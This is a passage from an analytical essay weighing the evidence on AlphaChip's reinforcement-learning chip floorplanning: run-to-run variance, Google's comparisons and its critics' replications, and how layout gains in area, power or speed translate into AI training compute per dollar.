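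With these weights, halving total lateness earns 40 points, while cutting both kinds of power by a tenth earns 8. For a company that pays a data centre's electricity bill, the power cut might well be worth more. Final measures remove the guesswork of a proxy, but someone still has to decide how to weigh lateness against power. The macros also stay fixed, so the contest measures how well a given floorplan is repaired, not how much a better floorplan would add.

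### Variation between runs

The results of layout tools can be partly a matter of luck, because the tools are sensitive to details that should not matter. They make long sequences of decisions, each of which limits the next, so a small early change can lead to a different layout. According to Cheng and colleagues, Cadence's macro placer gives identical results for identical inputs, but changing the target clock period by one picosecond, or the width of the floorplan by the smallest possible step, produces a different layout.

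The 2023 assessment measured how much results vary by chance by repeating the placement of Ariane with different random seeds and running each layout through the same commercial flow. The table gives the standard deviation as a percentage of the average. The clock period is the 1,300-picosecond target plus the largest amount by which any signal misses it.

| Final measure | AlphaChip, 18 runs | Simulated annealing, 6 runs |
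|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Standard-cell area | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Clock period | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Routed wirelength | 5.5% | 1.3% |
| TNS | 57% | 54% |

These figures combine two effects, since a new seed changes the macro layout and the commercial tool's output then changes in response. On BlackParrot, AlphaChip's power varied more, by about 1.1%. Timing can also change abruptly. The 2026 update ran simulated annealing on five versions of the 7-nanometre Ariane that differed only in how a program had grouped the standard cells. Four had a worst lateness of about 100 picoseconds and the fifth had 398, although its proxy cost was less than 2% above the average. Layouts from three releases of Cadence's placer also differed by up to 5% in routed wirelength and had total lateness between 129 and 197 nanoseconds, while their power was the same to within rounding.

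Whether a gain of 1% to 3% means anything therefore depends on what improved. Suppose a measure has a standard deviation of s, and a researcher runs an old and a new method n times each. A difference of d between the two averages stands out from chance, at about the usual 95% standard, if

n ≥ 8 × s² ÷ d².

On Ariane, power has a standard deviation of 0.5% between runs, so two runs of each method are enough to detect a 1% gain. Clock speed has a standard deviation of 2%, so detecting a 1% gain takes 32 runs of each method, and detecting a 3% gain takes four. A 2% faster clock in one run of each method is therefore very little evidence of a real gain, whereas a 2% power saving at the same clock speed could well be real.

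Reporting only the best of several runs can exaggerate an improvement. In the ten annealing runs of the 2026 update, total lateness averaged 94 nanoseconds, but the best run had 37. Comparing that run with the average would show a 60% improvement even though the method hadn't changed. For power, the same comparison would show a 0.6% improvement. Designers sensibly try several seeds and keep the best layout, but a comparison is fair only if the baseline gets as many attempts.

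### Measurements on silicon

Mirhoseini et al., Cheng et al. and Wang et al. all compared layouts using estimates from design tools. These tools calculate power and timing from models of transistors and wires at assumed temperatures and voltages. On a real chip, local heating, voltage dips and small manufacturing differences also affect power and timing. Many of the resulting errors in the estimates are the same for two layouts of the same circuit, so they matter less when comparing layouts than when predicting the absolute figures for one. But a layout that packs busy components tightly together could create a hot spot and lose some of its estimated advantage.

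Only a comparison of manufactured chips could settle this, and companies have little reason to make one. Each floorplan needs its own set of masks, the patterned plates used to transfer the layout to silicon, and masks for an advanced process are very expensive. A company with two candidate floorplans will normally manufacture only the one it expects to be better. Google has used AlphaChip layouts in its processors, but the measured speed of those chips can't be used to determine how fast the same circuit would have run with a floorplan designed by people. A company that did compare the two might not be free to publish the results. Even for simulated results on the 12-nanometre process, Cheng and colleagues had to report relative values to protect the factory's confidential data.

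A useful experiment would give each method the same netlist, cell library, clock target, software and number of attempts. The cheapest version would be a test chip with copies of one block in different floorplans, each with its own power supply so that engineers could measure it separately. They would run the same program on every copy, raise the clock speed until errors appeared, and record each copy's power at a common speed.

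Putting the copies on the same piece of silicon would greatly reduce the number of chips that need testing. If the maximum speed of separate chips varied by 5%, the formula above would require 200 chips of each version to detect a 1% difference. Neighbouring copies share most of that variation. If the difference between them varied by only 1% from chip to chip, four or five chips would be enough. Engineers would also have to swap the copies' positions on some chips, in case one location was cooler or better supplied with power.

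However, testing more chips would not remove the random variation between runs of the layout tool. Testing a thousand copies each of one AlphaChip floorplan and one human floorplan could show which of those two layouts is faster, but there would still be only one sample of each method. The test chip would need about 32 layouts from each method to detect a 1% difference in clock speed, given the variation on Ariane. Power varies much less between runs, so a first experiment could realistically measure power at a fixed clock speed with a handful of layouts per method.

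## What AlphaChip gained at Google, and whether the comparison was fair

Kokotajlo's figure of a tenth was a reaction to the AlphaChip results that Google published in 2021. Google's researchers had compared AlphaChip's layouts with those of the company's own engineers on blocks of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), the AI processors in its data centres. Outsiders cannot repeat that comparison because the blocks are secret. Some outsiders tested the released software on open designs and found it no better than existing methods, but Google's researchers answered that the critics had run the tests badly. The apparent gain depends heavily on which circuits each side used and what it compared AlphaChip with.

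### How AlphaChip places macros

A TPU block can hold a few hundred macros and millions of standard cells, so AlphaChip doesn't place every component itself. Mirhoseini and colleagues first run a partitioning program that groups closely connected standard cells into a few thousand clusters. They then turn the netlist into a graph whose nodes are the macros and clusters and whose edges are the connections between them. An edge has a weight of 1 if a signal passes through no registers between the two nodes, and the weight halves with each register. Nodes more than four registers apart get no edge. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues point out in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2026) that the code Google released counts only direct connections.

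A graph neural network, a type of network built for data of this shape, reads the graph. It starts from each node's type, size and position, and repeats two steps:

e_ij = f(v_i, v_j, w_ij)

v_i = average of e_ij over all neighbours j

Here v_i is a list of 32 numbers describing node i, e_ij describes the edge between nodes i and j, w_ij is that edge's weight, and f is a small neural network. After one round, a node's numbers reflect its direct neighbours. After several rounds, they also reflect components a few connections away, so two memories that serve the same arithmetic unit tend to get similar numbers.

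Mirhoseini and colleagues first trained this network on an easier task, predicting the wirelength and congestion of finished layouts. They gave it 10,000 example layouts, 2,000 for each of five TPU blocks, ranging in quality from nearly random to good. They then removed the layer that made the predictions and built the rest into the network that places macros.

The software divides the block into a grid, on average about 30 cells by 30, and places the macros one at a time, starting with the largest. For each macro, the network assigns every grid cell a probability. The software rules out grid cells where the macro would overlap another or push the local density above 60%, then picks one of the rest at random according to the probabilities. Once all the macros have positions, a conventional program places the clusters of standard cells, treating the connections between them as springs. The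 network receives its reward, the negative of the proxy cost, only after this last step.

To learn from these rewards, the network adjusts its probabilities so as to increase the average of

min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A).

A is how much better the layout turned out than a second network had predicted, and r is the new probability of a placement divided by its old probability. "Clip" replaces any r outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range. Goldie's doctoral dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Decision-Making* (2025), gives ε as 0.2. If a placement led to a better layout than expected, raising its probability improves the score only until the probability has grown by 20%, so one lucky layout can't change the network's behaviour very much.

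For their main results, Mirhoseini and colleagues first trained the network in this way on 20 TPU blocks for 48 hours, which is known as pre-training. The network could then place a new block in under a second, or train further on that block for up to six hours, which they call fine-tuning. On the blocks they tested, a pre-trained network reached a lower proxy cost after 12 hours of fine-tuning than one without pre-training reached after 24. Goldie later trained both kinds of network for about 60 hours on another TPU block and got layouts of comparable quality, so pre-training saved time on that block but didn't improve the final result.

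In the first production version, simulated annealing refined AlphaChip's layouts, mostly by flipping macros, and shortened the wires by about 1%. Google later replaced this step with a faster search. After this step, a commercial tool places the standard cells, and an outside contractor does the detailed routing.

### The comparison with Google's engineers

The 2021 article compares AlphaChip's layouts with human ones for five TPU blocks that were not among the 20 used for pre-training. The human layouts came from the production design of the previous TPU, which Goldie identifies as TPU v4. Engineers had worked on them for months. All the results are estimates that a commercial tool produced before detailed routing. In the table, the lateness columns give the human figure first, and the percentages are AlphaChip's change from the human layout.

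| Block | Worst lateness (ps) | Total lateness (ns) | Area | Power | Wirelength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 136 → 84 | 47.6 → 23.3 | +0.1% | −4.0% | +0.3% |
| 2 | 75 → 59 | 98.1 → 170 | −16.3% | −12.1% | −6.1% |
| 3 | 18 → 11 | 0.2 → 2.2 | −0.2% | −2.8% | +0.3% |
| 4 | 58 → 52 | 17.9 → 0.7 | −0.5% | +1.8% | −2.3% |
| 5 | 107 → 68 | 97.2 → 141 | −0.6% | +1.5% | −3.7% |

Across the five blocks combined, AlphaChip's layouts use 3.8% less power, 2.6% less area and 2.8% less wire. Most of this comes from block 2. Without it, the savings are 0.9% in power, 0.3% in area and 1.3% in wire. The article does not explain why block 2 improved so much more than the others, and five blocks are too few to show how often such a case comes up.

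The latest signal in AlphaChip's layout was less late than in the engineers' layout on all five blocks, but total lateness was higher on three of them. Mirhoseini and colleagues treat timing as a requirement to meet, and power, area and wirelength as quantities to minimize. Either layout would have gone through further repairs until it met the same clock target. AlphaChip's lower worst lateness therefore probably meant less repair work, and perhaps slightly lower power, more than it meant a faster chip.

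The article reports one layout per method for each block. The engineers supplied the figures for their own layouts and may have used a slightly different version of the commercial tool. On the open designs discussed earlier, power varied by about 0.5% to 1.1% between runs of AlphaChip. A difference of 1% or 2% on a single block is therefore weak evidence for either method, but the 12% difference on block 2 is far too large to be chance.

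Mirhoseini and colleagues also ran RePlAce, the analytic placer. They considered its layouts unusable on three of the five blocks, because signal delays were too long to repair or more than 1% of the wiring was over capacity. But RePlAce's wires were 2.6% shorter than AlphaChip's over the five blocks. The researchers had left RePlAce's timing-driven mode off, which put it at a disadvantage in a comparison of timing, although AlphaChip's own score doesn't include timing either.

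Their third comparison was with simulated annealing. They ran 80 versions with different settings for 18 hours and kept the best. The annealed layouts had on average 14% higher wirelength and 24% higher congestion than AlphaChip's. Annealing also used more computing time, counting one graphics processor as ten ordinary processors. The researchers gave only quick estimates of wirelength and congestion and did not run the annealed layouts through the commercial tool, so the comparison gives little evidence about power.

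### Rankings on more blocks

Google has also compared AlphaChip with other methods on larger sets of blocks, but has published only which layout won. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024), a reply to the critics, describes a blind test on 20 TPU blocks in May 2020. The engineer responsible for each block ranked layouts from AlphaChip, human experts and two leading commercial tools by their final measurements, without knowing which method had produced each layout. Seven other experts then reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial tool on 13 blocks and lost on 4, with 3 ties. It beat the other on 15 and lost on 1, with 4 ties. AlphaChip came first most often, followed by the human experts and then the commercial tools.

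If two methods were equally good, one or the other would win at least 13 of 17 decided contests about 5% of the time, and at least 15 of 16 about once in 2,000 times. So chance is a poor explanation, particularly for the second result. The blinding also makes it unlikely that the engineers favoured their colleagues' software. But Google designed the test and ran the commercial tools, and Goldie and colleagues do not report how much effort went into tuning each tool. They say that the vendors' licences prohibit public comparisons, so the names of the tools and the sizes of the differences are not public.

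Guadarrama's undated Google slides, *Circuit Training*, give results for 37 blocks of TPU v5. AlphaChip's layouts were better than human experts' on 26 blocks, equal on 7 and worse on 4. Again, this is very unlikely to be luck. The slides don't define "better" or mention blinding, and a layout that uses 0.5% less power would count as much as one that uses 10% less.

### Use in Google's chips

The TPU team adopted AlphaChip gradually. According to Goldie, the strange shapes of its layouts worried the engineers on TPU v4, so they sent the contractor only one AlphaChip layout, along with their own layout of the same block, for detailed routing and final checks. AlphaChip's layout passed and measured slightly better than theirs. Goldie also gives figures from before and after routing for one block of TPU v5. A few signals were marginally late before routing and none were late afterwards, and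 the contractor moved no macros, so the placement-stage estimates were reliable for at least that block.

Goldie and colleagues count 10 AlphaChip layouts in TPU v5e, 15 in TPU v5p, 25 in the next generation, Trillium, and seven in Axion, a general-purpose processor. Goldie adds that Ironwood, a TPU that Google announced in 2025, also contains AlphaChip layouts, and that the layouts use 3% to 6% less wire than those by human experts, depending on the generation. Goldie and colleagues also report that the chipmaker MediaTek has extended the method for its own products.

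Guadarrama found AlphaChip at least as good as the experts on 33 TPU v5 blocks, but TPU v5e and v5p together contain 25 AlphaChip layouts. The engineers therefore chose another layout for some of those blocks, possibly in part because they distrusted unfamiliar shapes.

Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher and one of AlphaChip's most persistent critics, has suggested that Google might accept worse layouts in its chips to support its research claims. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd, since the TPU is a multi-billion-dollar project and its engineers needed a long time to trust the software. Their answer is partly convincing, because a team that could have used its own layouts or a commercial placer repeatedly chose AlphaChip's layouts, so it must have found them good enough. But a design team may also choose a layout because it arrives months earlier, even if it is no better.

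### Did the critics run AlphaChip properly?

The first challenge came from inside Google. *Stronger Baselines*, an unpublished paper, claimed that a well-built annealing program outperforms AlphaChip. According to Goldie and colleagues, an independent committee at Google decided in 2022 that the experiments did not support this claim. They also say that Markov co-wrote the paper, later discussed it in a critical article without disclosing his role, and works for Synopsys, which sells competing software. Andrew Kahng, the senior author of the outside academic assessment, also has a competing interest because he helped create RePlAce.

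That assessment, in its 2023 version, is the more serious challenge because it includes new experiments. Goldie and colleagues made four main objections to it:

- Its authors did no pre-training, which the reply likens to testing a Go program that has never seen a game.
- They used 26 experience collectors, the programs that produce trial layouts for the network to learn from, while Google had used 512. They also had half as many graphics processors.
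- They stopped training too early on all four designs for which they published training curves.
- They tested on 45-nanometre and 12-nanometre processes, while Google's blocks used 7 nanometres or less. On the newer processes, wiring becomes congested at lower densities.

Cheng and colleagues responded to all four objections in their update. They raised the number of collectors to 256, doubled the length of training, and repeated runs that failed on the larger designs. They justified keeping eight graphics processors by citing a 2022 paper by Google researchers, which recommended an eight-processor setup and found that extra collectors mainly save time. They list no remaining gap on any of the objections. This is a little generous to their own work, because their hardware was still about half of what Google had used, although they also let the program run for much longer than six hours.

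Only one design allows a direct check on whether Cheng and colleagues used AlphaChip correctly. Google released a 7-nanometre version of the Ariane processor with the results of its own runs, the best of which had a proxy cost of 0.787. Cheng and colleagues did better, reaching 0.772 without pre-training and 0.761 with it.

The most important objection to the 2023 tests was that they left out pre-training. In August 2024, Google released a network that it had pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks, and Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned it on their test designs. On Ariane, which has 133 macros, pre-training made almost no difference to power and did not speed up convergence. It helped considerably on larger designs. On the 45-nanometre BlackParrot, the pre-trained network's layout used 31% less wire and 5% less power than the layout from a network trained from scratch. On a design made of four copies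 of Ariane, with 532 macros, training from scratch failed, while the pre-trained network produced a usable layout. Goldie and colleagues were therefore right that the 2023 tests had underrated their method on large designs.

Cheng and colleagues also tried pre-training on altered copies of a design, such as mirror images, and got worse layouts than with Google's network. Pre-training on copies of MemPool Group, a design with 324 macros, worked with three or four copies but failed with five or seven. Even ordinary training sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on the same machine with the same random seed. Google's engineers may know how to avoid such failures, but a company adopting the released software would have to solve them itself.

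The new tests only partly resolve the question about process nodes. They include a 7-nanometre academic library, which imitates a modern process but isn't used in any factory. Google's 7-nanometre Ariane uses a real process, but the released files lack the timing and layout information for a full place-and-route run, so Cheng and colleagues could compare only estimated wirelength. By that estimate, annealing's layout needed 14% less wire than AlphaChip's, and the one from Cadence's commercial placer needed 21% less.

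### AlphaChip against the alternatives on open designs

Cheng and colleagues compared AlphaChip, with pre-training, with four alternatives on three designs in three processes. The table gives the power of each alternative's layout after routing as a percentage of AlphaChip's, so a figure below 100 means the alternative used less power.

| Design | Process | Annealing | RePlAce | Cadence's placer | Human experts |
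|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane | 45 nm | 98.9 | 100.7 | 101.9 | 99.5 |
| Ariane | 12 nm | 99.3 | 101.8 | 99.3 | 98.3 |
| Ariane | 7 nm | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 100.6 |
| BlackParrot | 45 nm | 98.8 | 98.2 | 96.9 | 97.8 |
| BlackParrot | 12 nm | 97.8 | 96.7 | 94.9 | 95.4 |
| BlackParrot | 7 nm | 98.6 | 98.2 | 98.2 | 97.9 |
| MemPool Group | 45 nm | 101.4 | 100.2 | 96.4 | 98.4 |
| MemPool Group | 12 nm | 99.4 | 98.2 | 91.8 | 94.4 |
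| MemPool Group | 7 nm | 100.0 | 98.9 | 95.8 | 96.6 |
| Average | | 99.3 | 99.2 | 97.2 | 97.7 |

AlphaChip roughly ties with the others on Ariane but does worse on the two larger designs, especially against human experts and Cadence's placer. The experts spent less than 12 hours on each design, yet their layouts had less total lateness than AlphaChip's in all nine cases.

According to Goldie, Google's five TPU blocks had at most 131 macros each, close to Ariane's 133. On these designs with few macros, the results were a rough tie on Ariane and a combined saving of about 1% on four of the five TPU blocks, so the results conflict less than the two sides' conclusions do. But TPU blocks have far more standard cells than Ariane, and Google reports using AlphaChip on blocks with over 500 macros, so the number of macros cannot fully explain the results.

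The choice of designs may also put AlphaChip at a disadvantage. Its network learned from TPU blocks and was then tested on general-purpose processors, whereas Google applies it to new blocks that resemble the old ones. A company with a long series of similar chips should benefit more from pre-training than these tests suggest. Outsiders can't measure how much more without a set of related TPU blocks, which Google has not released. Cheng and colleagues also tested the method as published in 2021. Their main comparison left out a newer variant that Google now recommends, which uses DREAMPlace for the standard cells.

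### Annealing and computing time

Cheng and colleagues strengthened the annealing program by running 80 copies side by side and, at nine points in the run, replacing the weaker layouts with copies of the best eight. They also allowed more kinds of move than Google had in 2021. Compared with pre-trained AlphaChip, annealing produced layouts that used less power in seven of the nine cases and less wire in seven. AlphaChip's layouts had better timing, measured by total lateness, in six. Their conclusion that annealing remains superior is therefore fair for wirelength and power but not for timing. However, most of the power differences are around 1%, and each figure comes from a single run.

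Annealing's advantage in computing time is much clearer. On the 45-nanometre BlackParrot, fine-tuning AlphaChip took 64 hours and the equivalent of about 21,500 processor-hours. Annealing took about 900 processor-hours, and Cadence's placer took less than 3. At the cloud prices that Cheng and colleagues give, AlphaChip's layout cost about $2,100 and annealing's about $36. Google's own machines are faster, and its runs took at most six hours. Even $2,100 is trivial compared with the cost of designing a chip, so the extra computing matters only if engineers want to try very many layouts.

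In *Updates Spark Uproar*, an article in Communications of the ACM, Markov compares run times of 32 hours for AlphaChip, 12.5 hours for annealing and 0.05 hours for Cadence's placer. All three are short compared with the months that Google's engineers spent on a layout, which weakens the common criticism that AlphaChip is slow. In the same article, Patrick Madden, a computer scientist at Binghamton University, calculates that AlphaChip's layouts need 35% more wire than RePlAce's on a set of 18 chips. His figure measures only wire and relies on results from the 2023 assessment, which used AlphaChip without pre-training. On the modern designs in the later tests, RePlAce's average power was within 1% of AlphaChip's.

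### Commercial placers

Goldie and colleagues object to any comparison with Cadence's placer, saying that it is secret software that came out after their method and may have borrowed from it. Cheng and colleagues reply that versions of the placer were available in 2019 and 2020, before the *Nature* article appeared. They ran the 2019 version on the 7-nanometre Ariane. The resulting layout needed 13% less wire than pre-trained AlphaChip's and used almost the same power, but had more total lateness.

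The objection makes sense for assigning credit for a scientific advance, but it matters less for forecasting what chip companies gain, because a company can buy whichever tool works best, regardless of who developed it first.

Google's blind test and the open tests still disagree about commercial placers. The tools' versions and settings may have differed, and Google's network had been trained on TPU blocks. In the open tests, Cadence's placer also did best on the designs with the most macros, but Google hasn't published figures that would show whether this was true of its 20 blocks. The sizes of Google's wins are also unknown, so even a small advantage specific to TPUs could explain the disagreement.

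### Starting positions from a commercial tool

The critics also suspected that AlphaChip owed some of its success to commercial synthesis software, which estimates rough positions for all the components before AlphaChip runs. Google used these positions to even out the sizes of the standard-cell clusters. The 2023 assessment found that wires were up to 10% shorter when AlphaChip's preparation used such positions.

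Goldie and colleagues call that experiment contrived, because the critics placed all the components at a single point instead of skipping the step. In their own test on one block of a sixth-generation TPU, they skipped the step and asked the clustering program for more equal clusters. Wirelength fell by 0.8% and total lateness rose by 5%, both small changes. In a comment below the article in Communications of the ACM, a reader objects that this is a single, sparsely filled block, on which it might be hard to produce a poor floorplan.

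The updated assessment largely settles, in Google's favour, whether AlphaChip benefited from the commercial tool's starting positions. On the 7-nanometre Ariane, Cheng and colleagues got slightly shorter wires, lower power and less than half the total lateness when they used no starting positions instead of the tool's. They acknowledge that this differs from their earlier finding. The result covers only one design, but two groups with opposing interests have now found no benefit from the commercial tool's positions.

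### *Nature*'s review and the question of replication

In September 2023, *Nature* added a note to the article saying that it was investigating, and started a second round of peer review. Goldie and colleagues report that the review ended in April 2024. They quote a letter in which an editor recommended an addendum rather than a correction because there was "little that actually needs correcting". In September 2024, *Nature* removed the note and published the addendum, which clarified the method and included the test without starting positions. Google released the pre-trained network at about the same time.

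The decision is evidence against Markov's accusations of selective reporting and other misconduct, which Goldie and colleagues deny. It is less relevant to how well AlphaChip compares with other placers, because a journal can reasonably leave an article uncorrected if its experiments were honest and its description adequate, even if its baselines were weak or newer tools have since outperformed its method.

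Each side also complains that it cannot reproduce the other's results. Goldie and colleagues say that a separate team at Google reproduced the *Nature* results before releasing the code, and that they asked more than ten times for the netlists behind the 2023 assessment without receiving them. Cheng and colleagues have since published all their code and data, except what a factory's confidentiality rules forbid, and others have independently reproduced their annealing results. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published outside replication of Google's claims. Google did not supply results on public benchmarks when Communications of the ACM asked for them.

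### How large the gain is against each alternative

Google's figures imply that AlphaChip's layouts used about 4% less power than those of human experts, or 1% less without the one exceptional block. Google's engineers also usually ranked AlphaChip's layouts first. On open designs, the human layouts used 2.3% less power than AlphaChip's. Google's evidence is more relevant to AI chips because it comes from AI chips and from people who had to make the layouts work, but it includes figures for only five blocks.

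AlphaChip's gain over older algorithms depends on which version of them it is compared with. Its layouts used 3% less power than those of the 2020 version of RePlAce on Google's blocks, mostly because of the same exceptional block. A 2024 version of RePlAce and the improved annealing program both do about as well as AlphaChip on open designs.

The only published figures comparing AlphaChip with a current commercial placer show AlphaChip doing worse. Cadence's layouts used 2.8% less power than AlphaChip's on average, and up to 8% less. Google's blind test favored AlphaChip but dates from 2020. A company that already owns a good commercial placer can't count on any gain from switching to AlphaChip.

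Power or area improved by 10% or more on only one of Google's five blocks, Block 2, so the published evidence doesn't support Kokotajlo's figure as a typical layout gain from AlphaChip. But his forecast was about automated floorplanning in general, which includes commercial placers such as Cadence's. In the nine open tests, Cadence's layouts used about 0.5% less power on average than the human experts' layouts, and the software took at most two hours for each.

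## From a better layout to more training compute per dollar

Kokotajlo's second premise is that if automated floorplanning improved a layout by a tenth, training compute per dollar would also rise by about a tenth. That depends on what improved, because shorter wires, a smaller piece of silicon and a faster clock affect the buyer's costs in different ways. Published cost studies don't connect layouts to compute per dollar, so the conversion and two worked cases below are original calculations that combine published figures with stated assumptions.

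### The conversion formula

Over an accelerator's working life, training compute per dollar is

W ÷ (C_chip + C_system + C_energy).

W is the number of useful training operations, C_chip is the price of the accelerator, C_system is its share of the cost of the server, network and building around it, and C_energy is the cost of its electricity.

Suppose a new layout raises useful throughput by a fraction t, shrinks the logic die by a fraction a, and cuts energy use by a fraction p. The logic die is the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, as distinct from the memory chips packaged beside it. If the logic die makes up a share s_L of the total cost and energy makes up a share s_E, and if the die's cost is proportional to its area, compute per dollar is multiplied by

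(1 + t) ÷ (1 − s_L·a − s_E·p).

For small changes, this means

gain ≈ t + s_L·a + s_E·p.

An increase in throughput raises training compute per dollar by the same proportion, because a faster chip gets more work out of everything the buyer has paid for, including the building. Savings in area and power help only in proportion to their share of the total cost.

### What accelerators and data centres cost

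Nvidia's B200 is a useful example because a public estimate breaks down its production cost. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts high-bandwidth memory at $2,900 and advanced packaging, which joins the memory and logic dies into one module, at $1,100. The logic dies account for less than 15% of the production cost. Epoch AI also estimates that Nvidia's gross margin is about 80%, which implies a selling price of about $32,000.

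The B200 contains two logic dies of about 800 mm² each. Epoch AI assumes that a wafer costs $17,000 and that 40% to 70% of the dies work, with 60% the most likely figure. About 65 dies fit on a wafer, so at 60% about 39 work, and a pair costs about $870. Some modules fail during packaging, which destroys their dies and memory. If 80% survive, the middle of Epoch AI's range, the cost of the dies rises to about $1,090 per working accelerator. This is 17% of the accelerator's production cost but only 3.4% of its price.

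Other AI chips have a similar breakdown. Epoch AI estimates that logic dies made up 13% of component spending across Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon accelerators in the last quarter of 2025, with a range of 9% to 19% if all the component costs vary at once. Memory's share grew from 52% to 63% in two years, while the share of logic dies hardly changed.

Epoch AI models a data centre in the United States with one gigawatt of computing equipment, filled with Nvidia's GB200 systems. Construction and operation together cost $8.5 billion a year. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* attributes 60% of this total to servers, and puts the initial investment at $38 billion and operating expenses at $0.9 billion a year.

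The energy bill follows from the model's other assumptions. The equipment runs at an average of 71% of its rated power, cooling and other overheads add 14%, and electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour:

1,000,000 kW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 ≈ $590 million a year.

Energy is about 7% of the total cost. If the servers lasted only three years, the total would rise to $13 billion a year and energy's share would fall to 4.5%.

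The accelerators' share of the server price is missing, but three quarters is a reasonable assumption. The site would then spend about $16 billion on half a million accelerators, and their logic dies and packaging would cost about $1.1 billion at the figures above. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, an article on Investing.com, provides a rough check. It reports an estimate by the brokerage Bernstein that foundries, the companies that manufacture chips, receive $1 billion to $1.2 billion per gigawatt.

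The table shows the resulting cost shares. The second column replaces Nvidia's price with the production cost and leaves everything else unchanged. This approximates the costs of a company that designs its own accelerators, although such a company also pays its manufacturing partners a margin.

| Share of total cost | Accelerator at selling price | Accelerator at production cost |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | 1.5% | 2.4% |
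| Rest of the accelerator, including any margin | 43.5% | 11.7% |
| Energy | 7.0% | 10.9% |
| Rest of the servers, network, building and staff | 48.0% | 75.0% |

For a buyer who pays Nvidia's price, a 1% rise in useful throughput is worth as much as a 14% cut in the energy bill or a 65% cut in the cost of the logic dies. Running costs made up a quarter of the total cost of the hypothetical $40,000 accelerator used earlier, so that example overstated the value of power savings at a real site.

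### The area channel

A smaller die lowers costs in two ways. More dies fit on each wafer, and a larger fraction of them work. A common approximation for the number of dies on a round wafer is

dies per wafer ≈ π·d² ÷ (4A) − π·d ÷ √(2A),

where d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of a die. The second term subtracts the incomplete dies at the edge. On a 300-millimetre wafer, cutting the die from 800 to 720 mm² raises the count from about 65 to 73.

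Yield improves because a smaller die is less likely to contain a manufacturing defect. If defects fall at random, the fraction of working dies is e^(−A·D), where A is the die's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. A yield of 60% at 800 mm² then becomes 63% at 720 mm². The wafer produces about 46 working dies instead of 39, so each costs 16% less, although its area is only 10% smaller. The term a in the formula is therefore more accurately defined as the fraction saved on the cost of the die.

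This calculation probably overstates the benefit of better yield. Designers of large chips include spare units and switch off the faulty ones, so dies with defects can often still be sold. If defects never ruined a die, the 10% cut in area would reduce its cost by 12%.

The designers can instead keep the die at its original size and fill the free space with more arithmetic units. This is often the more attractive choice for the largest AI chips. Lithography machines can't print a single die much larger than about 850 mm², so the designers of an 800 mm² die can't enlarge it much to fit more units. The extra units raise throughput, and in the formula compute per dollar rises in proportion to throughput, whereas shrinking the die affects only 1.5% of the total cost.

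Smaller dies don't necessarily lead to more accelerators. In *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI identifies memory as the main bottleneck in 2025 and expects the shortage to continue through 2027. The four large American designers used only about 11% of the world's most advanced logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, and could outbid phone and computer makers for more. While memory is scarce, eight extra dies from a wafer save money, but they can't all go into additional accelerators. However, Epoch AI expects advanced wafers to become a more serious constraint as AI chips move to newer processes, which would make die area more valuable.

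### The power channel

A circuit's dynamic power is

P = α × C × V² × f,

where α is the activity (how often signals change), C is the capacitance, V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency. A better floorplan mainly reduces C by shortening the wires. The saving depends on what fraction of the capacitance belongs to wires, since the rest belongs to transistors, which stay the same unless the tools can also make them smaller.

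The most detailed measurement dates from 2004, when Magen, Kolodny and colleagues analysed an Intel processor with 77 million transistors in *Interconnect-Power Dissipation in a Microprocessor*. Wires accounted for just over 50% of its dynamic power, the inputs of logic gates for 34%, and other parts of the transistors for the rest. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) concludes, partly from this measurement, that wires have probably come to dominate power use. *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (2026) also attributes more energy to wires than to gates in modern chips, and puts dynamic power at about 90% of the total for a phone chip in typical use. If half of a chip's dynamic power went into wires and dynamic power were 90% of the total, 6% less wire would save about 2.7% of its power.

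Experiments on open designs suggest a smaller saving. When Cheng and colleagues scrambled the macros in AlphaChip's layouts, power rose by about 0.1% on Ariane and 0.2% on BlackParrot for each 1% of added wire. Pre-training AlphaChip on BlackParrot also cut power by about 0.2% for each 1% reduction in wire. These results come from particular processors and software, but they measure the effect of macro placement more directly than a breakdown of capacitance does.

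Magen and colleagues' measurements help explain the difference. Wires supplied about 80% of the capacitance of connections between blocks, but only about 25% to 40% within a block, where macro placement has its main effect. About 10% of the connections consumed 90% of the dynamic power. A placer that minimises total wirelength gives the same weight to a wire that switches every cycle as to one that rarely switches, so it can remove a lot of wire without saving much power.

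A tool that targets the busiest wires can save much more power. Magen and colleagues modified a router to give these wires shorter paths and more space, then shrank the gates that drove them. They projected that this would save about 14% of an average block's dynamic power with no loss of speed. The cells stayed in their original positions, so the gain came from routing and gate sizing rather than the floorplan. Still, the result shows that total wirelength is a poor guide to how much power physical design can save.

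The position of whole blocks also affects power. In *Measuring and Modeling On-Chip Interconnect Power on Real Hardware* (2016), Adhinarayanan, Paul and colleagues ran two versions of a test program on an AMD graphics processor. Both read the same amount of data from one corner of the chip's cache, but one sent it to nearby arithmetic units and the other sent it about 10 millimetres further. The longer distance raised the whole chip's dynamic power by 5%.

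Ordinary programs depended less on these long connections. Across 22 applications, the links between the arithmetic units, caches and memory controllers used 5.6% of dynamic power on average and 14% at most. These figures are far below Magen and colleagues' 50% because they exclude the shorter wires inside each unit. In a model by Adhinarayanan and colleagues, placing the shared cache near the arithmetic units instead of near the memory controllers cut the power used by the links between the small caches and the memory controllers by 48%. Those links used about 3% of the real chip's dynamic power, so a similar improvement there would save about 1.5%. The team projected that long links would use 8.9% of dynamic power if the chip moved to a 7-nanometre process, so such a change would save more.

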